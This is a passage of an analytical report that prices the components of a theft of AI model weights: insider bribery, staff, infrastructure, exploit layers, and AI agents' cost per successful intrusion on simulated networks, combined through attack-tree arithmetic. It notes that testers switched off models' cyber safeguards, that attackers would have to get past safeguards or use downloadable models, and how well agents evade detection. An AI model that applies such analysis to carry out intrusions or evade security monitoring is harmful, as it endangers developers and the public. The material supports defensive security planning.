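| 1 in 20 | $1.1 million | $2 million |
| 1 in 100 | $5.1 million | $6 million |

In the middle row, a bribe ten times as large almost doubles the total. With the smaller bribe, the total more than quadruples if the success rate falls from one in twenty to one in a hundred. Court cases provide some information about bribes and almost none about success rates, so the best-documented input may have the least effect on the total.

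The inputs also affect each other. A recruiter who spends more on choosing candidates should get fewer refusals, and a larger offer should persuade more people. An attacker would look for the cheapest combination, which may not include the smallest bribe.

The formula leaves out the attacker's loss, *L*, when someone reports an approach. This loss includes a recruiter's imprisonment, the expense of replacing him, and the delay while the target is on alert. If *r* is the chance that someone will report an approach, the cost becomes (*c* + *rL*)/*p* + *B*. If one approach in ten leads to a report and each report costs the attacker $500,000, the $1.1 million in the example rises to $2.1 million. At these rates, the attacker should expect two reports for every successful recruitment. If the first report ends the campaign, the chance of recruiting someone before then is one in three.

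Kriuchkov's own penalty was fairly mild. When the U.S. Department of Justice charged him, it announced a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. After he pleaded guilty, the judge sentenced him to roughly the time he had already spent in jail, followed by deportation. The group lost his services and, as the department's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* describes, its chance at the company's data, but it had not yet paid the insider.

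RAND argues that recruiting is less risky for the attacker than people without intelligence experience tend to assume. Recruiters can hide whom they work for and what they want, so an employee who reports the approach may not expose the real client. They can also claim a purpose the employee already supports. RAND's examples include an employee who believes AI progress should be slower. In the formula, a successful disguise lowers *L* and raises *p*. It does not necessarily reduce the harm to the rest of the operation, since a report may lead the company to watch its staff more closely no matter who made the approach.

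A hardened developer can make recruitment more expensive without paying its employees more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include security training in their level 2 benchmark for protecting algorithmic insights. At level 4 they add strict rules on international travel and require staff to report certain relationships. These measures should make reports of recruitment attempts more likely and give recruiters fewer opportunities to meet staff. Level 4 also requires two people, or a team, for access to highly sensitive insights. An attacker who needs two recruits pays at least $2.2 million in the original example, and has to find two people whose combined access is sufficient.

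The number of people with access matters even more, because the formula holds only if the attacker never runs out of candidates. If 50 employees can read the weights and each has an independent one-in-twenty chance of accepting, the chance that all of them refuse is about 8 percent. If the developer cuts access to ten people, that chance rises to 60 percent. The attacker could then spend the whole recruiting budget and still have no source.

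### Who appears in the record

The table of payments is a poor sample of insiders. It contains people whom investigators identified and one who reported the offer himself, but not people who took money undetected or who declined an approach and told nobody. Kriuchkov claimed that his group had succeeded at several companies and that an insider from its oldest project, three and a half years earlier, still worked for the target. He was trying to reassure a nervous recruit, so this may be false. If it is true, the group had several successes, but its only public price comes from an attempt that failed.

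It is hard to say whether the known cases are biased toward large or small payments. Large payments are harder to hide, so they may be overrepresented. But an intelligence service that pays a valuable source well will also take more trouble to conceal the money, so the largest payments may go undetected. Careless people are probably overrepresented too, such as Abouammo, who advertised his bribe for sale on Craigslist.

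The recorded payments also bought different things. Abouammo passed on information about users, and the support agents copied records they could access in their jobs. Neither payment shows what it would cost to have an insider copy a closely guarded file past several layers of security. Williams is the closest case, but he was selling tools with a resale market, and their price depended on what the broker could do with them. The harm to the employer is no better a guide to an insider's price. Coinbase estimated that its breach could cost up to $400 million to remedy, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025), but that figure includes expenses that the insiders neither caused alone nor profited from.

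One way to adjust for the job is to estimate what the employee would lose. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an engineer at an AI developer earns $1 million a year, would forfeit five years' pay if the company found out, and puts the chance of discovery at 30 percent. The expected loss is $1.5 million, not counting the risk of prison. An engineer who thinks only about money should refuse less than that, so the sums paid to Abouammo look far too low for such a person. The estimate depends on how likely the employee thinks discovery is, which is presumably why Kriuchkov told his candidate about the insider who had kept his job.

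### Sources without a market price

Some human sources never ask for money. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade because she objected to American policy in Central America. RAND contrasts her with Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who claimed that he spied only for money, although people who knew him suggested other motives. An estimator would learn little from the going rate for a spy about the cost of recruiting either of them.

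A source who takes no payment can still be expensive. In the original example, removing the $100,000 bribe lowers the total only from $1.1 million to $1 million, because nearly all the money is spent on the approaches. The cost falls much further when the source volunteers, because the attacker doesn't have to pay for a search. An employee who steals a model for his own reasons, like some of the insiders in RAND's OC3, needs no outside budget.

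Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite one case involving AI secrets under human intelligence, and it doesn't give a price either. It is a 2025 indictment alleging that a Chinese national who worked for a major US technology firm uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start a technology company. Their account mentions no bribe. If the allegation is correct, the reward he expected was the new business, and its value depended on what he could do with the information.

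Threats also have no list price. RAND notes that even minor criminals can threaten violence against an employee, while a state can imprison people or put pressure on their relatives. Russia, for example, has been accused of forcing Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. A state that already controls police and prisons spends little extra to make such a threat, but a private group cannot buy the same power. According to RAND, more severe threats are more difficult and risky to make, so coercion can be hard to carry out even when it adds little to a budget.

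In placement, the attacker chooses the person before the employer does. A state may train someone for years to make them a strong candidate for a sensitive job. RAND considers this much more costly than recruiting an existing employee, but more reliable once the person is in place. The training is also reusable, since many organisations select candidates by similar criteria. A state may therefore already have suitable people when a new AI company becomes a target, and the company pays their salaries once it hires them.

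For a hardened developer, the total cost of human sources may depend more on how many an attacker has to place than on the price of each one. In the level 4 benchmark of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, encryption separates groups of staff so that a planted employee can reach only one area of research. That employee is still hard to detect, but an attacker who wants access to every area needs several, and each has to be hired and get into the right team.

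The same researchers found that experts considered human intelligence highly feasible for all five tiers of attacker, including OC1, whose budget is at most $1,000. These ratings don't imply that a bribe costs less than $1,000, because the category also covers former employees who share what they know and people who reveal something in conversation without realising that anyone is collecting it. The researchers' examples of attacks open to every tier include using former employees and deceiving current ones, but not bribery. The ratings are also for obtaining algorithmic insights, which leak more easily than weights.

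The ratings also don't measure how often an attempt would succeed. Each expert answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score means that most of the experts thought a tier could carry out the attack. The success rate could still be one in five or one in a hundred, which in the example with a $100,000 bribe would put the cost of a source at $350,000 or $5.1 million, respectively.

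## The price of operator time and infrastructure

Labour cost is the number of people on an operation, multiplied by how long they work and the cost of employing each person. Employment costs include salary, taxes, benefits, equipment and training, as well as pay between assignments. A private contractor also charges a profit margin.

The cost of operator time can vary tenfold depending on the employer and the country. Suppose a contractor in a high-wage country costs $300,000 per person a year and a state employee in a low-wage country costs $30,000. The table applies these assumed rates to the team sizes in RAND's three upper tiers, counting "several months" as six months and "years" as three years.

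| Team | Person-years | Cost at $30,000 a year | Cost at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3: ten people for six months | 5 | $150,000 | $1.5 million |
| OC4: 100 people for one year | 100 | $3 million | $30 million |
| OC5: 1,000 people for three years | 3,000 | $90 million | $900 million |

How these sums compare with a tier's budget depends on whether the budget has to cover wages.

If each person does 1,500 hours of useful work a year, the two rates come to $20 and $200 an hour. The lower rate saves nothing if the cheaper team takes ten times as long. It can also understate the operation's cost to the state. Skilled operators are scarce, and a government that assigns ten of its best to target an AI developer gives up the other work they would have done that year, which may be worth far more to it than their salaries.

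### Who else is on the payroll

An estimate that counts only the operators will be too low. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) divides a state's cyber force into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisational structure. Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, considers people the most important part, and many of the people he lists do not carry out intrusions themselves. Besides operators and the specialists who find flaws and write code, a force needs testers, system administrators, and staff who register accounts or buy tools from private companies. It also needs strategists to choose the targets, analysts to process what the operators collect, and other analysts to study how people in the target organisation are likely to react.

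Some of these costs, such as legal review, fall mainly on states, because criminal gangs don't submit their operations to it. Smeets describes lawyers who train operators, review plans and monitor operations, and who helped draw up the mission checklist for a 2016 US operation against the Islamic State's use of the internet. A theft of model weights may also need less analysis afterwards than a theft of emails, because the attacker knows in advance which files matter. The attacker would still need someone who understands how the developer stores and runs its models.

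Suppose ten operators need twenty support staff on the same pay. The labour bill is then three times the cost of the operators alone, and a tool that eliminated the operators' cost would save only a third of it. The ratio is invented, but leaving out the support staff would distort an estimate more than a moderate error in salaries would.

Testing takes up much of this extra time. Smeets quotes the security specialist Dan Geer, who thinks it is surely harder to know what a tool will encounter in the target, and how to cope with it, than to find an exploitable flaw. An attacker who tries an unreliable tool on the target risks discovery, so they have to test it elsewhere first.

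Labour can also replace some of the exploits. Rob Joyce, who then led the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency, said in a talk Smeets quotes that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. He was speaking about large networks in general, and a hardened developer should be harder to break into. An attacker with cheap, capable staff has less reason to pay a broker for exploits. Peter Williams's contracts averaged about $500,000 per exploit component. If labour costs $200 an hour, a component at that price is worth buying if it saves more than 2,500 hours of work. At $20 an hour, it would have to save 25,000 hours, or almost 17 person-years.

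Organisation affects how many hours an operation takes and how likely it is to stay secret, though it has no hourly rate. According to American University's review of Smeets's *No Shortcuts*, a good structure brings together people's knowledge and resources, while a poor one can increase the risk of exposure by blurring the line between military work and espionage. Secrecy can also slow the work, since people who may not discuss an operation with colleagues cannot easily borrow their solutions.

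### Infrastructure

Smeets distinguishes the infrastructure used to run an operation from the infrastructure used to prepare for one. He calls the first kind control infrastructure, which includes domain names, email accounts and the servers operators use to communicate with compromised machines. Attackers generally abandon it after a failed operation, so its cost counts toward that operation alone.

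Infrastructure can be cheap. A simple operation may need only one server, according to Smeets, and the criminal phishing service in RAND's appendix would cost $2,400 for six months. The provider spreads its own costs over many customers. Sophisticated attackers pay more for infrastructure that is hard to detect and hard to shut down. Fancy Bear, a Russian hacking group, spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. That would employ one person for about three years at the low rate in the table, or for less than four months at the high rate.

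The $95,000 does not include every cost of the operation. Smeets notes that an organisation may run whole operations just to take over legitimate web servers for later use. The attacker pays no rent for those servers, but its operators spent time taking them over.

States spend heavily on preparatory infrastructure, which includes databases for finding and mapping targets and "cyber ranges", simulated networks for training staff and testing tools. Smeets gives the example of a database where the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ stores details of computers belonging to network engineers around the world. States rarely discard this infrastructure after an operation, even a failed one.

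Each operation's share of this spending depends on how many operations the spending supports. A state that spends $20 million a year on ranges and databases spends $200,000 per operation if it runs 100 that year, or $2 million if it runs ten. Criminals mostly avoid the expense by choosing targets that need little preparation, which is harder when the target is one particular developer with strong defences.

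### Pricing an AI agent's work

An AI agent can do some of an operator's work for the price of the computing power it uses. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposes a way to measure the savings. The researchers argue that a model's score on hacking exercises is little help to defenders deciding what to do, and that the main danger is a fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills.

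Their method resembles the way statisticians measure inflation. They used records of past incidents and more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks to build a "basket" of seven typical types of attack, including phishing and attacks that use zero-days. For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from attackers. To find these, they used timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical cases.

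Evaluators next test a model on the bottlenecks. They measure how quickly it completes a task compared with a person or an ordinary tool, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task against other targets. They combine the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher for models that could lower attackers' costs more.

If stage *i* costs *c*ᵢ without AI, and AI saves a share *r*ᵢ of that cost, the total cost with AI is the sum of *c*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ) over all stages. Suppose an operation spends $600,000 on technical work that an agent can do and $400,000 on everything else. An agent that saves 90 percent of the technical cost reduces the total from $1 million to $460,000, and even a free agent could not reduce it below $400,000.

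Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on their 50 challenges, and it solved 11. It succeeded on 40 percent of the challenges that involved avoiding detection or attribution, but only 6.25 percent of those that involved exploiting flaws. These success rates don't measure savings in dollars, and much stronger models have since appeared. The results show why the stages need separate measurements, since a single average would have hidden this sixfold difference.

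### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run agents through entire simulated intrusions. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, which at the assumed rates would cost $400 for the state employee and $4,000 for the contractor.

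AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished in six of ten attempts. The agents started with access to the network and faced no active defenders, and the test did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms on a real network.

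AISI did not give the cost of the Mythos Preview attempts, each of which could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a run of that length at roughly $85 for either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. It estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. None of these four models completed the range in AISI's tests, so these figures are not the price of a successful intrusion.

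An attacker needs to know the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a Mythos Preview attempt cost $85, the three successes in April cost about $283 each and the six in May about $142 each. At five times that price, they cost about $1,400 and $700. Either way, the agent is much cheaper than the $200-an-hour contractor, but at the higher price each success costs more than 20 hours of the state employee's time. Token prices should therefore matter most to attackers who pay high wages or cannot find skilled people.

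AISI reported much stronger results in December 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route for the agent to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* had reported that it held the best result on The Last Ones. A model's cost on an easy network can therefore be a poor guide to its cost on a hard one, where it may never succeed.

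| Model | Range | Runs that succeeded | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | $429 (median) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 (median) |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports median run times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Dividing the costs by these times gives $10 to $11 an hour for both models; the newer one was cheaper because it finished sooner. That hourly rate is about half the one assumed for the state employee and a twentieth of the contractor's, though an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's.

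These figures are for a network that lacked much of what a hardened developer would have. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines but had nobody to respond to alarms. One of Windows' built-in security features was off, the software updates dated from before September 2026, and the network was small, with no real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models' goal was to gain administrative control, which is narrower than finding a set of weights and copying terabytes of data out unnoticed.

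Other limits of the test could make the price too high or the success rate too low. Help Net Security reported that AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

### How cost rises with difficulty

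Tests on single tasks show how quickly spending can rise as the work gets harder. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of an agent's token limit raised its success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each additional point cost more than the last. Attempts were still cheap, at about $10 on average and under $60 for the most expensive.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found the same pattern in dollars. It tested several models on 39 hacking-competition challenges and stopped each attempt at a spending cap. With a cap of $0.80, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1 percent of the challenges at an average of $1.03 per solution. Raising the cap to $2.10 increased its success rate to 86.4 percent, but the additional solutions cost about $4.60 each. Using the $1.03 average for the hardest challenges would therefore greatly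 underestimate their cost.

An attacker also has to account for models refusing to help. In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge, $0.42, but it refused more than 90 percent of attempts and solved only 9.4 percent of the challenges. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt. AISI had switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards before its tests, so a member of the public would not get the same result for $168. An attacker would have to get past the safeguards, obtain a version without them, or use a downloadable model. AISI found that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed models.

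An agent can lower the level of skill an attacker has to hire, even if a person remains in charge. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes difficult exercises that most novices and technically trained people failed to solve in 2025, even with eight hours and a chatbot based on the best models of that August. With newer agents, people with no cybersecurity expertise can solve them all. A component estimate could therefore use a generalist's wage for some work that used to require a specialist.

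These figures go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. An estimate based on token costs therefore needs to include the model and the date.

### What tokens do not replace

An attacker still has to get access to the network. The agents on The Last Ones started with network access, and those on Zero Energy had no login credentials but had more network access than AISI had planned. Token prices don't include the cost of the exploits or human sources that provide such access to a hardened developer. Mathur quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would also need to avoid or outpace any security team that was watching.

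The evidence on whether agents can avoid detection is mixed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considered the models of early 2026 noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). *AgentCyberRange* (2026) likewise found that agents left warning signals when the simulated network had defences, and that their results varied widely between runs. But when AISI ran agents against a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product identified none of their activity as a security event. A developer that relies on such a product could miss an agent that a better-equipped team would catch.

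The Zero Energy results leave the question open. Peter Haigh, an NCSC official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

The risk of detection adds much more to the cost of an attempt than tokens do. As an invented example, suppose an attempt uses $200 of tokens and has a 10 percent chance of exposing the operation, which would cost the attacker $500,000 in lost access, burned exploits and delay. The expected cost is then $50,200 per attempt. If half of attempts succeed, each success costs about $100,400, of which tokens account for only $400. Halving the chance of exposure would save the attacker about $50,000 per success.

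Cost per success on a test range is a better measure for some attackers than for others. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, recommends it for attackers with limited resources who go after many systems and do not need to succeed every time. An attacker who wants one developer's weights cannot switch to another target after a failure, and the next attempt will probably be harder because the developer is on alert.

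A careful attacker would want to rehearse before the first attempt, which adds back the costs of testing and preparation. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post. If five people had worked on it throughout, the labour would have cost about $62,500 at the low rate and $625,000 at the high one. An attacker who built a comparable copy of a developer's network would pay hundreds or thousands of times the price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, and would first need to find out what to copy. Agents may do some of this work too, but the published costs per run do not include it.

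Speed could make up for some lack of stealth. The Jakarta Post reported that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took just over five hours, so a team that needed a day to investigate an alarm would have been too late to stop it. The attacker would still have to move the weights out before anyone cut the connection. An attack like this gives up secrecy, and the exploits and infrastructure behind it probably couldn't be reused, so their full cost counts toward a single operation.

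## Adding the parts into one figure

Security analysts often use an attack tree to combine prices. An attack tree is a diagram that divides an attack into smaller and smaller steps. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. The thief's goal, opening the safe, is at the top. Below it are four ways to do that: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily. Some of these divide again. For instance, one way to learn the combination is to overhear it, which requires the thief to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it aloud.

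In *Beyond 2014*, Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019) trace attack trees to older "threat logic trees" and say the method is popular partly because it is simple. The uses they list include a study of the cost, difficulty and time of attacks on a system that tracks goods with radio tags.

### The sum and minimum rules

An attacker must complete every step on a route, so a route costs the sum of its steps. If several routes reach the goal, the attacker needs only one, so the attack costs as much as the cheapest route. If *c*ᵢ is the cost of step *i*, the cost of an attack is the smallest sum of *c*ᵢ along any route.

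Schneier used the minimum rule to test a countermeasure. The cheapest way into his safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises by $60,000 to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, because the thief switches to threats.

*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) credits Mauw and Oostdijk with showing when an analyst can apply such rules one branch at a time, starting from the bottom of the tree. This works for cost because adding the same step to two routes does not change which is cheaper: *a* + min(*b*, *c*) = min(*a* + *b*, *a* + *c*). *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) uses the same definition as a standard example, and *How hard can it be?*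 (2024) applies it to attack campaigns catalogued by MITRE, an American research organisation.

Time and skill combine differently from prices. Steps that people carry out in parallel take as long as the slowest one, and an attack requires the skill of its hardest step. An operation's price therefore doesn't show how long it will take, and an attacker who has enough money can still lack the time.

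The prices at the bottom of the tree also depend on who is attacking. In O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract from a handbook on secure servers, the example prices are for an attacker who hires someone for each task. For a skilled attacker who does the work personally, time estimates might be more useful.

### Forgotten steps and forgotten routes

Because of these two rules, an omission can make the total too low or too high. In the earlier example, the estimator compares a $3 million software attack with a $400,000 attack through a bribed employee and reports $400,000. If the employee also needs $150,000 of help to get the files out, the true cost is $550,000 and the estimate was too low. If the attacker could instead get in through a supplier for $250,000, the estimate was too high. Forgetting a step in the software attack doesn't affect the total, because the attacker would not have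 chosen that attack.

Missing steps are easier to find than missing routes, which make a developer look safer than it is. An estimator can follow a route from beginning to end and ask whether it would work, but has no similar way to check that the list of routes is complete. Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary, though he admits that an attack may still be missing. RAND assumes that there are kinds of attack that security experts do not yet know about, particularly among those available to states.

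Uncertain prices bias the estimated cost of the cheapest route downward, even when the tree is complete. Suppose two routes each cost $1 million, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be $500,000 or $1.5 million, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but at least one will be $500,000 three times out of four, so the lower of the two averages $750,000. The bias grows with the number of routes.

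### When steps fail

The sum rule assumes that everything the attacker pays for works. If an operation has four steps that cost $1 million each and succeed half the time, the plain sum is $4 million, but an attacker who tries each step once has a one in sixteen chance of completing all four.

If the attacker can repeat a failed step, a step that succeeds with probability *p* takes 1/*p* tries on average, which is two here. Each step then costs $2 million on average, and the whole operation costs $8 million. In general, the average cost of an operation is the sum of *c*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ over its steps, where *c*ᵢ is the cost of one try at step *i* and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the try succeeds.

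The cost is much higher if any failure ends the attempt and the attacker has to buy everything again. The attacker always pays for the first step, but reaches the second half the time, the third a quarter of the time and the fourth an eighth of the time. An attempt therefore costs an average of $1 million × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛), or $1.875 million. Since one attempt in sixteen succeeds, each success costs an average of $30 million.

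Even that assumes the attacker can buy the steps one at a time. An attacker who has to pay for all four before starting spends $4 million on every attempt and $64 million per success. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) similarly assumes that the attacker pays for a step whether or not it succeeds and can try each step only once.

Real operations probably fall between these cases, because some failures go unnoticed and others alert the target. *Quantitative Security Risk Modeling and Analysis with RisQFLan* (2021) models a fictional bank robbery in which the bank can detect failed attempts to blow open the vault, so the first attempt has a 32 percent chance of leading to a lockdown.

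Suppose one failure in three ends the four-step operation, and the attacker can retry the step after any other failure. Each try then has a one-in-two chance of success and a one-in-six chance of ending the operation. A step takes 1.5 tries on average, and the attacker gets past it three times out of four.

| Consequence of failure | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average cost of an attempt | Expected cost per success |
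|---|---|---|---|
| No step ever fails | 100% | $4 million | $4 million |
| The attacker repeats the failed step | 100% | $8 million | $8 million |
| One failure in three ends the attempt | 32% | $4.1 million | $13 million |
| Any failure ends the attempt; steps bought one at a time | 6% | $1.9 million | $30 million |
| Any failure ends the attempt; all steps bought in advance | 6% | $4 million | $64 million |

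The order of the steps also matters when failure means starting again. Suppose two steps cost $1 million each, and one succeeds 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. A success costs about $12 million on average if the risky step comes first and $21 million if it comes last. Attackers often cannot choose the order, since many steps depend on earlier ones.

Information can save money in a similar way. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) gives an example in which an attacker wants to disable at least one of two components. Each has a 50 percent chance of developing a fault, and an attack on a component costs 10 units and works only if it has a fault. An attacker who has to commit in advance to attacking both pays 20 units for a 75 percent chance of success. Seeing the faults first leaves that chance unchanged but lowers the cost to at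 most 10 units, and to 7.5 on average.

That example separates expected cost from maximum cost, which matters to anyone with a fixed budget. In the $64 million case, an attacker with $10 million can afford two attempts and has a 12 percent chance of success. For a 90 percent chance, the attacker would need $144 million, enough for 36 attempts.

All the figures for the four-step operation assume that the steps fail independently. Suppose instead that the target's security team is distracted half the time, and that every step works when it is distracted and none works when it isn't. An attacker who completes the first step will then complete the rest, so half of all attempts succeed. If the attacker buys the steps one at a time, a success costs $5 million on average instead of $30 million.

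### What layers of defence add

RAND's benchmarks require more independent security layers at each level from SL3 upwards. A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even if all the others failed. If an attacker has to buy one zero-day for each layer, the exploits cost roughly the number of layers times the price of a zero-day. The table shows this estimate for RAND's 2024 price range and for three newer prices. The calculation is only an illustration, and RAND doesn't make it.

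| Benchmark | At RAND's $10,000 to $2.5 million | At $40,000 | At $500,000 | At $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, two layers | $20,000 to $5 million | $80,000 | $1 million | $6 million |
| SL4, four layers | $40,000 to $10 million | $160,000 | $2 million | $12 million |
| SL5, eight layers | $80,000 to $20 million | $320,000 | $4 million | $24 million |

The $40,000 is the top contest prize in May 2026 for breaking software that serves AI models. The $500,000 is roughly what Peter Williams's contracts promised per component, and the $3 million is the upper end of Crowdfense's 2024 offer for a Chrome chain. Crowdfense's highest offer, $9 million for a phone exploit chain, would bring the cost of eight layers to $72 million, but there is little reason to think that each layer of a server's defences would cost as much to defeat as a phone.

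If exploits sometimes fail, the cost per success grows faster than the number of layers. Suppose each layer needs one exploit, which costs $500,000 and works 90 percent of the time. The chance that all of them work is 81 percent with two layers, 66 percent with four and 43 percent with eight. If the attacker has to replace the whole set after a failure, a success costs $1.2 million with two layers, $3 million with four and $9.3 million with eight, so quadrupling the layers from two to eight multiplies the cost by about seven and a half.

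One flaw that defeats several layers has the opposite effect. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give a small example that fits this case. An attacker has to pass two barriers. Exploit *a* (cost 3) or *b* (cost 2) defeats the first, and *b* or *c* (cost 4) defeats the second. An analyst who prices each barrier separately chooses *b* both times and gets a total of 4, but the attacker has to buy *b* only once, so the true cost is 2.

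The same mistake could double an estimate for eight layers. If one flaw defeats five of them, the attacker needs four exploits instead of eight, and at $500,000 each the cost falls from $4 million to $2 million. Such layers would not be independent in RAND's sense, but that definition depends on what the security team believes, and the team may not know about the shared flaw. The estimator also can't correct for this with a simple rule. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree.

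Some layers of defense cannot be priced in exploits. At SL4, RAND recommends hardware that limits how much data can leave the system holding the weights, for example to 5 percent of their size per year. A software exploit does not raise that limit. At 5 percent per year, a full copy would take 20 years, though the delay could be shorter because a compressed or partial copy might still be useful to a thief.

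### A worked estimate

The following estimate is the stand-alone cost of one attempt against a developer with four independent layers of defense. "Stand-alone" means that the attacker starts with no tools, staff, or access. The attacker needs one exploit for each layer, one human source, ten operators, twenty support staff, and infrastructure.

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four exploits | $160,000 | $2 million | $12 million |
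| One human source | $350,000 | $1.1 million | $6 million |
| Thirty staff | $450,000 | $3 million | $9 million |
| Infrastructure | $2,400 | $95,000 | $720,000 |
| Total | $960,000 | $6.2 million | $27.7 million |

The exploit prices come from the previous table. For the human source, the low and middle cases assume a $100,000 bribe, with one approach in five succeeding in the low case and one in twenty in the middle case. The high case assumes a $1 million bribe and one success in a hundred. Staff work for six months at $30,000 a year in the low case, and for a full year at $100,000 in the middle case and $300,000 in the high case. The infrastructure is a rented criminal service in the low case, a setup similar to the one Fancy Bear used in 2016 in the middle case, and that setup plus a $625,000 practice network in the high case. Many of these inputs are assumptions, so the total illustrates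 the method and is not a finding about any company.

The range from $960,000 to $27.7 million is too wide to be a fair summary, because reaching either end requires four low or four high values at once. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) extends the sum and minimum rules to inputs that are only roughly known. Another approach gives each input a probability distribution and calculates the distribution of the total. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do this for quantities such as the number of attackers, using the PERT distribution. This distribution runs from a low limit *a* to a high limit *b*, peaks at the most likely value *m*, and has a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6.

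For the four exploits, the formula gives a mean of $3.4 million, well above the middle value of $2 million, because the high value is far from the other two. The mean for staff also exceeds its middle value, but by less, and the total has a mean of $8.9 million. An estimator who added the four most likely values would report $6.2 million, about 30% less. Murray and colleagues call it statistically unsound to combine most likely values directly.

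The four parts are probably correlated, since exploits would be scarcer, recruitment harder and the work longer against a better-defended developer. If the parts varied independently, the total would have a 90% chance of falling between about $5 million and $14 million, with a standard deviation of $2.7 million. If all four rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be $4.6 million.

The next table shows which inputs cause the spread. In the two middle columns, one part changes at a time while the others stay at their middle values. The last column assumes the parts are independent.

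| Part | Total if this part is low | Total if this part is high | Share of the total's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | $4.4 million | $16.2 million | 54% |
| Staff | $3.6 million | $12.2 million | 33% |
| Human source | $5.4 million | $11.1 million | 12% |
| Infrastructure | $6.1 million | $6.8 million | Under 1% |

Better evidence about exploit prices would therefore improve this estimate far more than better evidence about server prices, which would hardly matter. Replacing the ten operators with AI agents at almost no cost would lower the middle total by only $1 million, to $5.2 million.

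The chance of success matters more than any of the four prices. If half of all attempts succeed and the attacker has to buy everything again after a failure, the middle total of $6.2 million becomes $12.4 million per success. If one in ten succeeds, it becomes $62 million. The difference of almost $50 million is about four times the effect of moving exploits from their low to their high value. This probability has no market price, and leaving it out of an estimate means assuming it is 100 percent. An attacker who can keep the exploits and staff after a failure would pay less for the next attempt.

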